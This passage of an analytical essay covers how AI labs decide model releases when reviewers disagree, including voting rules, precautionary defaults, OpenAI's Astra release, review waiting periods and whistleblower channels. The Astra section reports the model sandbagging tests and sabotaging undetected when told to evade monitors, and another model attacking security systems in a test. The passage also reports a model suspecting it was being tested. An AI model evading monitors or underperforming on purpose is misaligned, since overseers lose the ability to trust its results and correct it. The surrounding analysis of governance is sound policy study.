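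With reviewers like these, a lone objection is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. A safe model gets exactly one objection 33% of the time, and a dangerous model only 2.8% of the time, because several reviewers object to most dangerous models. If one model in 100 is dangerous, a model with one objection and four approvals has a less than 0.1% chance of being dangerous, because the four approvals outweigh the objection.

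This reasoning applies only to judgements that nobody can check. A tester who has found a prompt that gets weapon instructions past the filters can show it to the other four reviewers, and it would make no sense for them to outvote her. A lab could therefore require a fix for any demonstrated failure and count votes only on matters of opinion.

### When reviewers share a blind spot

The figures in the table depend heavily on the assumption that reviewers make errors independently. Suppose instead that one dangerous model in five has a flaw that none of the panel's tests can reveal, and that reviewers do better on the other dangerous models, so each still misses 30% overall. With a single veto, the share of dangerous models that get through rises from 0.24% to 20%. Under the majority rule, which requires three objections, it is 21%. The veto therefore adds almost no protection, yet it still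 stops 41% of safe releases, compared with 0.9% under the majority rule. Before a lab gives five people a veto, it should make sure that they use different tests and start from different assumptions. This also matters when a lab pools staff forecasts.

In 1986 the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways for organisations to approve projects. In what they called a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one of several units can approve a project alone. Hierarchies reject more good projects and polyarchies accept more bad ones, so hierarchies do better when bad projects are common or cause large losses.

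In OpenAI's procedure, a model passes from testers to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and then to the chief executive, who can approve a model that the SAG advised against. The levels therefore protect less against a missed risk than they would if each could block deployment. A chief executive who trusts the SAG may also look less closely at a model it has approved, and the SAG may let a doubtful case through if it expects the chief executive to be careful.

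### When reviewers hold back

People with a veto may also choose not to use it. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror who doubts that the defendant is guilty can change the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. In that case everyone else has apparently seen signs of guilt, so she may conclude that her doubt is mistaken and vote to convict too. When all the jurors reason this way, unanimity can produce many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

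A release that needs five approvals works in the same way. A reviewer with worrying results knows that her veto matters only if her four colleagues approve, and four approvals are strong evidence that the model is safe. Suppose again that one model in 100 is dangerous, and that a disaster is 99 times as bad as a delay. If the reviewers all share these values and vote without talking to each other, Feddersen and Pesendorfer's reasoning leads to an equilibrium, in which no reviewer could do better by changing only her own vote. In this equilibrium, a reviewer with worrying results objects only about 60% of the time. The panel stops 27% of safe releases and allows 6.4% of dangerous ones.

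If the company required two objections to block a release, the reviewers could vote honestly without doing worse. The panel would then stop 8.1% of safe releases and allow 3.1% of dangerous ones. In this case, both error rates are lower than when one objection is enough.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) adds two features of real trials to the jury model: jurors can talk to each other, and a jury that fails to agree causes a mistrial. Under certain conditions, each feature gives jurors an incentive to vote honestly, and when they do, unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule. AI labs are closer to Coughlan's version of the model, because colleagues discuss the evidence and reviewers can reconsider a blocked release after more tests. But discussion may not be as full as Coughlan assumed. Feddersen told Chen (2002) that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as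 well as some people have thought".

A lab can avoid much of the problem by asking each reviewer to report their findings in writing before anyone knows how the others will vote. The reviewers then don't have to guess whether their colleagues saw something reassuring, and the decision-maker can combine the findings.

### Other companies can still release

A veto binds only the company that grants it. Suppose that five companies each have an equally dangerous model, and each has an independent 30% chance of misjudging its own as safe. The chance that at least one of them releases its model is 83%. When any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic member decides, so the group takes the step too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this happens even if everyone wants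 only the common good, and proposed a principle of conformity to discourage people from acting alone.

Conformity also has drawbacks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a blog post that criticises the idea, notes that Bostrom and his colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle of conformity. Many people who went against their peers turned out to be right.

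A veto inside a company creates the opposite problem. The most pessimistic reviewer decides, so the company stops too often. The two problems don't cancel out. If rivals are about to release equally dangerous models, a veto at one lab does less to protect the public, though the lab still avoids adding to the danger. If the lab is well ahead, its veto may be the only thing keeping a dangerous ability out of use for several months. The case for a strict veto is therefore strongest for the first model to reach a new threshold.

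### Treating doubt as a crossed threshold

Labs mostly rely on a default rule rather than counting objections. If they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, they treat it as if it had. Reviewers who disagree about what the model can do only have to agree that the question is still open.

The formula shows why this is often sensible. If stronger safeguards cost $5 million and would prevent a $10 billion disaster, they are worth having whenever the chance of that disaster without them is above one in 2,000. No test of a model's knowledge of biology can show that the risk is lower than that.

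Anthropic used the rule for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests related to such weapons. Some outside red-teamers also found it different in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic had not decided whether Opus 4 was over the threshold, and it expected such decisions to take longer as models came closer to the threshold. It released the model with the stronger protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and continued to evaluate it. Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less, did not come close to the threshold.

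The new protections included classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous information. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that stealing a file as large as a model would take a long time.

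The default did not hold up the release, because Anthropic had prepared for it. After launching Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to build the protections for its next, most advanced model whether or not that model turned out to need them. By the time anyone had to argue about Opus 4, the remaining drawbacks were moderate extra computing and some blocked requests from legitimate users. Early preparation lowers *D*, which makes caution worthwhile at a lower probability and easier for a sceptical colleague to accept.

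It is less clear whether Anthropic had a choice about applying stronger protections to Opus 4. Anthropic presented them as a precaution that its policy allowed, and reserved the right to remove them if it found that the model was below the threshold. But in the same announcement, it said stronger protections were mandatory for any model it had not yet shown to be far enough below a threshold, including Opus 4. The difference would matter in a harder case, because executives can drop a voluntary precaution when it becomes inconvenient.

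The rule also depends on what counts as ruling something out. For Opus 4, better results on some tests were enough to leave the question open. Nine months later, for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ruled out the threshold for AI research using a staff survey with a 50% cutoff, about a thousand times the one-in-2,000 limit in the example above. A lab could prevent this drift by stating the highest probability at which it would still consider a threshold ruled out.

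The default may eventually apply to every new model, because a company that cannot show that one model is below a threshold will rarely be able to show it for a more capable successor. Staff will then argue less about whether a model is dangerous and more about whether its safeguards are good enough, and the default does not help them decide that.

### Astra, from 7 August to 3 September 2026

OpenAI's decisions about Astra show how the default works when the safeguards are not ready. A few days of tests, along with expert opinion, had shown large advances in coding and hacking. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it published this the next day. It had rated all its earlier models High at most. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time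 a frontier lab had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government.

OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new controls, which included isolated test environments, tighter limits on networks and tools, and stronger encryption for the model's weights. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. These measures were in addition to the two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face incident.

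By 18 August many Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first, and it admitted that the higher security standards had caused great cost and delay to its research. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, also remained on hold because the company wanted to see how the model behaved in smaller runs first.

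According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic, a competitor, saw no need for a similar pause, believing that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one. The two companies may have differed in their evidence about their models, their confidence in their safeguards, or how much risk they would accept, but their public statements are not enough to tell which.

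On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run but kept some smaller experiments on hold. Four days later it announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold. During one test, the model had found and used two previously unknown security flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. The company also had evidence that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to misbehave. It had built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

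OpenAI acknowledged in a briefing that its restrictions on Astra's cyber tools would prevent some companies and public agencies from using the model to fix their own security weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. A reviewer who wanted wider access could therefore have argued for it on grounds of safety as well as revenue.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, and on the same day disclosed a finding that reviewers could reasonably have disagreed about. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could underperform on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being caught. OpenAI relied on that monitoring as one layer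 of protection. It noted that these results came mostly from tests where people told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall.

One reviewer might have accepted this answer because a well-behaved model has little reason to evade monitoring. Another might have replied that monitoring exists in case the company is wrong about the model's behaviour, so good behaviour in tests can't make up for a weaker monitor. In its posts about Astra, OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone inside the company made that argument, what the SAG recommended, whether its members agreed, whether anyone asked for a longer delay, or whether executives overruled an objection. It also doesn't say whether it had already settled on the Critical rating when it restarted the large training run.

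Under the default rule, doubt about Astra's capabilities was enough on its own to place the model under stricter treatment. To release it, OpenAI had to judge that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its framework has no default for when reviewers disagree about that. If doubt about safeguards counted like doubt about capabilities, the company would have to hold a model back until its red team could no longer show a serious failure. Caution would then be the default for release decisions too, but the process would be slower and somebody would still have to define "serious".

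Some critics wanted rules that outsiders could predict. After the slowdowns that summer, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Rules with a clock

A time limit can make a default more predictable. Some set a deadline for the decision so that arguments don't go on too long, and others give reviewers a minimum time to look for problems.

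OpenAI's shortest time limit applies to top-priority monitoring alerts in its own research. Anyone who wants to continue has 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false, and if the argument is still unresolved, the work pauses. This suits research because a pause loses a few hours of computing and staff can undo it, while a break-in might be impossible to undo. The weakness is that the clock starts only when the alert is sent. OpenAI aims to send it within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so an agent could work for up to an hour before anyone has to stop it. The pause also depends on people doing what the company expects, whereas monitoring in the customer version of Astra can stop a suspicious task automatically.

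In 2026, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review for Claude Mythos Preview, in which reviewers looked for signs of misalignment before staff could use the model more widely as an agent inside the company. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) point out in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic acknowledged that long tasks with network access were hard to test in a short time. In about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test, which makes good behaviour in a short review less reassuring.

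A day of review is enough to catch an obvious failure and to let a worried engineer speak up before hundreds of colleagues start using the model, but it is too short to watch an agent work on a project for a week. Verma and Tkeshelashvili recommend shifting the emphasis to gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Under that approach, reviewers who disagree after a day could give a small group of users access and decide again a week later, with evidence from real work.

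On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a longer wait. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. The commitment is an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could become longer. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

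The 14-day wait ends whether or not the reviewers agree. A researcher who finds something alarming on day 13 has to persuade an executive to extend it. A more careful design would end the wait automatically only if no serious finding was still unresolved.

The wait would also be hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and knows when training ended. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) had proposed a version that others could verify. A developer would send an outside auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of the model. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, initially ten days and possibly rising to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version to respond to a specific incident. The developer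 could keep training the model during the wait, because having to stop would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models the path to AI systems that could automate all AI research and then nearly all white-collar work. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the group's median estimates of how much a wait would slow this progress. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout this period, it would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of white-collar work by about four. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's forecasting model to estimate that superintelligence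 would be delayed by 37 days with a 14-day wait and 126 days with a 60-day one. These delays are small compared with the years that some critics want, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thought the commitment almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compared it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland was more positive because the wait has some effect and lets a company practise a method it could later extend.

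Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explains that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic could extend the delay in January if it was not satisfied with its progress. According to Nolan, Amodei also described moving dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow.

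People disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although it thought this was slightly too low. Both could be right, because a company can lose much of its lead over a rival in six weeks, while dangerous capabilities arrive at nearly the same time if its research continues. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic would have paused pretraining then anyway as part of its normal cycle. If so, it gave up even less. Investors did not seem to mind, since the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the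 announcement.

The main purpose of the delay was to improve security and alignment, so its value depends less on the two or three days than on how much the extra work lowers the chance that someone steals the model or that it behaves dangerously. That reduction is the difference between *p* and *q* in the formula. More than 100 people working on those problems could make a large difference even if progress elsewhere hardly slows.

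In January, Anthropic's staff may disagree about whether security has improved enough to start training. They can't settle this just by waiting out the six weeks, but they will find it easier to settle if the company wrote down in November which attacks its security had to withstand and which alignment tests the next model had to pass.

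## Dissent channels and protection for employees who object

An employee who loses an argument about a release, or never gets a hearing, can take the objection past her manager through a dissent channel. Anthropic and OpenAI both have one, and California law now requires large developers to provide one. These channels are most useful to someone who thinks a colleague broke a rule, and employees who think executives made a bad decision within the rules have a much weaker claim to an answer.

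### One objection at Anthropic

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic knows that colleagues criticised a draft Risk Report in writing, and suspects that the chief executive and the RSO approved the report without receiving the criticism. The Responsible Scaling Policy requires that they receive it, so if she is right, the company broke its policy.

In February 2026 Anthropic added a way for employees who are unsure whether something is a breach to ask about it informally. This is useful because many apparent breaches turn out to be misunderstandings, and a formal accusation can damage relations with colleagues even when it is mistaken.

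If her doubts remain, she can file a report under her own name or anonymously. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, notes that Anthropic takes anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. But if only four people knew about the missing criticism, an anonymous report will not hide her identity well, and she will depend more on the company's promise to protect her from retaliation.

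She also chooses who receives the report. The options include the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Because her complaint concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. When AIWI analysed the reporting policy, such complaints went to Anthropic's president. The president, Daniela Amodei, is also a director and the chief executive's sister, so sending the complaint to her would still satisfy the Responsible Scaling Policy. An engineer also complaining about the chief executive would probably prefer a director from outside management.

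Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct the problem if the report is right, and document what it found. It sets no deadline. In this case the correction could be quick, since someone could send the executives the missing criticism and ask them to decide again. But the policy doesn't require a pause in the meantime, so customers may be using the model before the investigation ends.

Anthropic's board gets a quarterly update on reports of possible breaches, including those the company could not substantiate. That makes it harder to hide a complaint, and a director who sees five unproven complaints about the same team can ask why. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, and could find a missed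 step that nobody had reported.

### When nobody broke a rule

Now suppose the two executives did read the criticism and approved the model anyway. The engineer puts the chance of serious harm at 2% and thinks they should have waited. The Responsible Scaling Policy leaves that decision to them, so she has no breach to report. She could use a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, which Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists alongside the anonymous line and an emergency alert system. She could also write to the executives, but the policy doesn't require them to answer.

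Anthropic has a second, internal whistleblowing policy. It covers credible safety concerns even when no specific rule has been broken, according to Anthropic's survey response for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies' safety practices by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. This broad coverage is encouraging, but outsiders can't see what the company does with such concerns.

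The difference between a breach and a bad judgement has probably mattered more since Anthropic gave its executives more discretion in February 2026. Under the old policy, releasing a model without the specified safeguards would have been a breach that anyone could report.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has one procedure for misconduct, such as breaking the law, and another for AI safety concerns, which include weak safeguards, gaps in red-teaming and risks from new abilities. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, assigns it to an investigator without a conflict of interest, and normally provides an update within 30 days.

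At OpenAI, a safety concern goes to the Compliance team, which consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can refer the concern to senior leaders, the SAG or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also conclude that the right people have already considered the matter and take no further action. OpenAI stresses that this is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the employee when the review is over, but sets no deadline.

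This procedure would help a tester whose results never reached the SAG. It would help less if the SAG and the chief executive had read the results and set them aside, because Compliance checks how the decision was made and does not have to judge whether it was right. The policy says that if a decision followed good reasoning and real debate, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is true, and a company has to be able to end an argument, but an employee who thinks the debate reached a dangerous answer has no right to a second opinion.

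OpenAI also divides reports between the two procedures in an odd way. It treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct but lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as a safety concern. A report that a team skipped a required test by mistake could therefore go through the procedure with no deadline.

### What other labs publish

The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies' whistleblowing policies out of ten. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. The other five scored 1 or less, and two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, got zero. The scores are rough. The institute gave no points where it had no information, so a company with a decent but secret policy could get zero. OpenAI got full marks for giving feedback on time, although its deadlines apply only to misconduct. It got no marks for letting investigators exchange messages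 with an anonymous reporter, even though its policy explicitly allows this.

Google describes its channels in a public code of conduct but keeps the detailed policies internal. In an earlier survey, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google said employees could go to regulators as well as senior leaders if the company missed its deadlines. xAI said its policy covered only violations of the law, so it would not have covered an employee's concern that a legal release was dangerous. OpenAI reported no deadlines in that survey but added them two months later.

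Meta is developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework. Employees will be able to report anonymously, but every report will eventually reach the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, who may have helped make the decision being reported.

None of the nine companies publishes figures on how many reports it receives, how long it takes to answer or how often a report changes a decision. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish whistleblowing statistics every year. Without such figures, nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can tell whether a dissent channel has ever delayed a model. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy.

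The number of reports alone would be hard to interpret. Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of hospital units found that units with better leadership and closer teamwork had higher rates of detected medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them. A lab with no reports in a year may have few problems, or its staff may be afraid to raise them. It would help more for labs to publish the share of reports that are anonymous, how long they take to answer reports, and how many reports led to a change.

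Known disputes are also hard to judge from outside. The Future of Life Institute records that OpenAI fired an executive in January 2026 after she had opposed a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination, which she denied. An engineer at Google DeepMind claims he lost his job for protesting against military work, but Google disputes his account. When an employer has a plausible reason for a dismissal, the outcome depends a lot on which side has to prove its case.

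### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response, and must normally share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. The law also protects these employees from retaliation if they tell the authorities that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

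SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so breaching a framework can now break the law. The protection for reporting a danger matters more to someone who disputes a judgement, because it doesn't depend on a breach. But it is hard to qualify for. A tester with a working method for getting weapon instructions out of a released model might qualify, but an engineer who thinks a risk is 2% when executives think it is 0.5% probably would not.

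The protection against retaliation covers only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor who labels data, or a salesperson who overhears a worrying conversation, would have to rely on other laws or on company policy. OpenAI's policy also covers contractors and interns.

Rights under a law are also easier to enforce. AIWI points out that internal policies usually create no enforceable rights, because American employment contracts typically let a company dismiss people at will. Under SB 53, an employee who shows that a report contributed to her dismissal wins unless the company can provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

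AIWI also cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk. The figure doesn't establish that, because if 95% of whistleblowers go to their employer first, about 95% of the cases would involve people who had done so even if internal reporting made no difference. The figure does show that keeping a complaint inside the company doesn't guarantee safety.

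Illinois has passed similar rules in SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive requires companies to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive protects people who go to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for AI companies lists publishing the whistleblower policy and giving annual reminders about it as examples of a healthy risk culture.

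These laws seem to have influenced the companies. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* connects OpenAI's revision with SB 53 and the AI Act. OpenAI dated the new policy 12 January 2026, less than two weeks after SB 53 took effect, and the policy directs staff to the California attorney general's hotline. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of employees' reports, which should provide the first public figures on how often AI staff report to the state.

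### Procedures for professional disagreement

Some American government agencies have procedures for experts who think a decision is wrong, whether or not anyone broke a rule.

At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, an engineer who disagrees with a draft decision can refuse to concur and put her reasons on record before a manager signs it. Once the agency has taken a position, she can file a Differing Professional Opinion. Under the NRC's 2015 rules, a panel of three people who were not involved in the decision, including one from a list she can suggest, examines her argument. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides and replies in writing, with a target of about four months. She can appeal to the agency's top staff official and ask the NRC to publish the file.

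The procedure guarantees a substantive answer, but it can be slow. In July 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that new evidence about earthquake faults meant the plant was operating outside its licence. The agency rejected his view in May 2014 and his appeal that September. In 2016 seven NRC engineers instead used a procedure meant for the public to petition their own agency about an electrical flaw in nuclear plants. Other staff have feared the consequences of objecting, and a 2018 internal study examined reprisals against employees who raised differing views and the chilling effect on their colleagues.

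NASA's formal dissent process is designed for decisions that can't wait four months. When time allows, the two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. They take it to the next level of management, which must give the dissenter a documented decision. The dissenter can appeal level by level up to NASA's administrator. NASA sets no fixed deadline but expects people to escalate disputes quickly. Since the loss of the shuttle Columbia, it has also had engineers and safety officers whose funding and chain of command are separate from those of the projects they check.

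When dissent is recorded, everyone can know who objected, why, and who accepted the risk, as happened at NASA in June 2006. The agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam from the fuel tank could still damage it. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They put their objections on record but did not appeal, because the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, though that is little evidence of who was right.

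The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could challenge foreign policy directly. Messages go to the Secretary of State's Policy Planning Staff, which should acknowledge them within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. Senior officials receive copies, and the rules forbid reprisals.

Diplomats have usually sent only a handful of messages a year, and it is hard to show that these changed policy. In 2016, 51 officials called for military strikes against the Syrian government, but President Obama did not order them. In July 2021, about two dozen diplomats warned that Kabul could fall soon after American troops left, and urged a faster evacuation. The department was already planning to fly out Afghans who had worked for the United States, so it is hard to tell what the warning changed. The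 ban on reprisals has not always reassured people. In 1971, the department recalled Archer Blood, the consul general in Dacca, after he and his staff condemned American policy on the killings in East Pakistan. In 2017, when around a thousand officials reportedly signed a message against a travel ban, the White House press secretary suggested that they accept the policy or leave.

| Procedure | Covers a judgement that broke no rule? | Who answers | Deadline | Appeal |
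|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's noncompliance reports | No | RSO, another executive or a director | None, but "promptly" | None published |
| OpenAI's AI safety concerns | Partly, by checking who decided and with what information | Compliance team, with experts | None | None published |
| NRC's Differing Professional Opinion | Yes | Senior manager, after a panel reports | About four months | To the top staff official |
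| NASA's formal dissent | Yes | Next level of management | None fixed | Up to the administrator |
| State Department's Dissent Channel | Yes, on foreign policy | Policy Planning Staff | 30 to 60 working days | No separate step |

An AI lab would need something faster than the NRC's procedure, since OpenAI took less than four weeks to go from its first public warning about Astra to releasing it. NASA's joint document would be easier to copy. Two people who know the evidence could write one in a day, and would find out whether they disagree about the facts or about how much risk to accept. For disputes that continue after the launch, a lab could add an NRC-style panel and let the dissenter suggest one member. The panel could review the decision within a few weeks, while the model was in limited use. Neither step would create much risk of deadlock, because the dissenter would not have a veto.

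### Why employees stay silent

A good procedure achieves little if people are unwilling to use it. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in several industries for a study published in 2003, and 85% remembered at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear that others would see them as troublemakers. Many also worried about damaging relationships or thought that speaking up would make no difference.

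James Detert and Edmondson interviewed nearly 200 people at a large technology company and later tested their findings on other groups. In a 2011 paper, they described beliefs that keep people quiet even when their boss has done nothing to discourage them from speaking up. Employees tend to assume that they need solid data or a solution first, that they should not go over their boss's head or embarrass the boss in public, that the boss will take criticism of a project personally, and that speaking up will hurt their career.

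Several of these beliefs could keep an AI lab's staff quiet. The testers who felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off had no solid data. Using a dissent channel usually means going over the boss's head, which feels wrong to people even with a well-written guarantee against retaliation. An informal inquiry like Anthropic's helps because an employee can use it without accusing anyone or proving anything.

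A promise not to retaliate also won't persuade employees who think speaking up is pointless. They need to see that earlier objections got a serious answer. A lab could circulate anonymised summaries of each objection and its response, including objections it rejected. OpenAI's policy of telling an employee when a review has ended is less useful for this, because her colleagues learn nothing from it.

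In a 2007 study of a restaurant chain, Detert and Ethan Burris found that employees spoke up more when they thought their managers were open to ideas, and that this link was strongest among the best performers. The study was based on surveys, so it can't establish that openness caused people to speak up. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, Edmondson found that teams did more to learn, including discussing mistakes, when members felt safe taking risks with each other. Neither study measured whether people would challenge a decision worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which is likely to take more courage.

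People are also less likely to speak up when they know that others have the same information. Insiya Hussain and colleagues reported this effect in 2019 and compared it to bystanders who each wait for someone else to help. As a hypothetical example, suppose someone who alone knows about a flaw would report it half the time, but each of ten people who know about it would report it only 5% of the time. If the ten decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is 40%, so the flaw is less likely to be reported even though more people know about it. This suggests that, before a launch, a lab should ask named people directly whether they object.

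### Non-disparagement agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, estimated that he was giving up about 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox revealed the terms, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about them. The company removed the terms and released most former employees from the promise. It said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but the threat of losing equity can keep people quiet even if the company never takes it.

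In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were legal. They asked companies to drop agreements that ban criticism over risks. Whistleblowers Blog's *Open letter from OpenAI employees highlights concerns around oversight and whistleblower protections* lists their other demands: an anonymous channel that reaches the board and regulators, a culture of open criticism, and no retaliation against people who go public.

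OpenAI replied, in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included directors. This partly met the demand for a channel but did not address going public.

In July, whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. They alleged that under the agreements, staff could have faced penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators and had to waive their right to whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures. WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks* reports that a spokesperson responded to the allegations by saying that OpenAI's policy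 protected such disclosures and that the company had already removed the non-disparagement terms. In 2025, Grassley introduced a bill that would protect AI employees who report security vulnerabilities or violations of the law, and stop companies from using contracts to remove that protection.

The companies have since accepted some of the letter's demands. In July 2024, Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements, and it now promises that any such clause will leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. OpenAI says it has no non-disparagement clauses except where both sides have agreed not to criticise each other. Other companies have been slower to change. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company, with a fine of $50,000 for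 each breach.

The right to go public remains the most disputed demand. OpenAI (2026) lets staff report to government agencies but still forbids them to reveal trade secrets in public, citing national security. Some limit is justified, because an employee who publishes a way past a model's safeguards could cause the harm she is warning about. But trade secrets can also include test results and launch plans, which readers would need to judge her warning. As a compromise, the letter proposed that employees could go public only while the company had no adequate anonymous process. OpenAI could reply that it now has one, but a critic could object that a process with no deadline or appeal is not adequate. This dispute would matter less if there were an independent regulator with technical staff, because employees could show it the full evidence without publishing it.

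### Leaving

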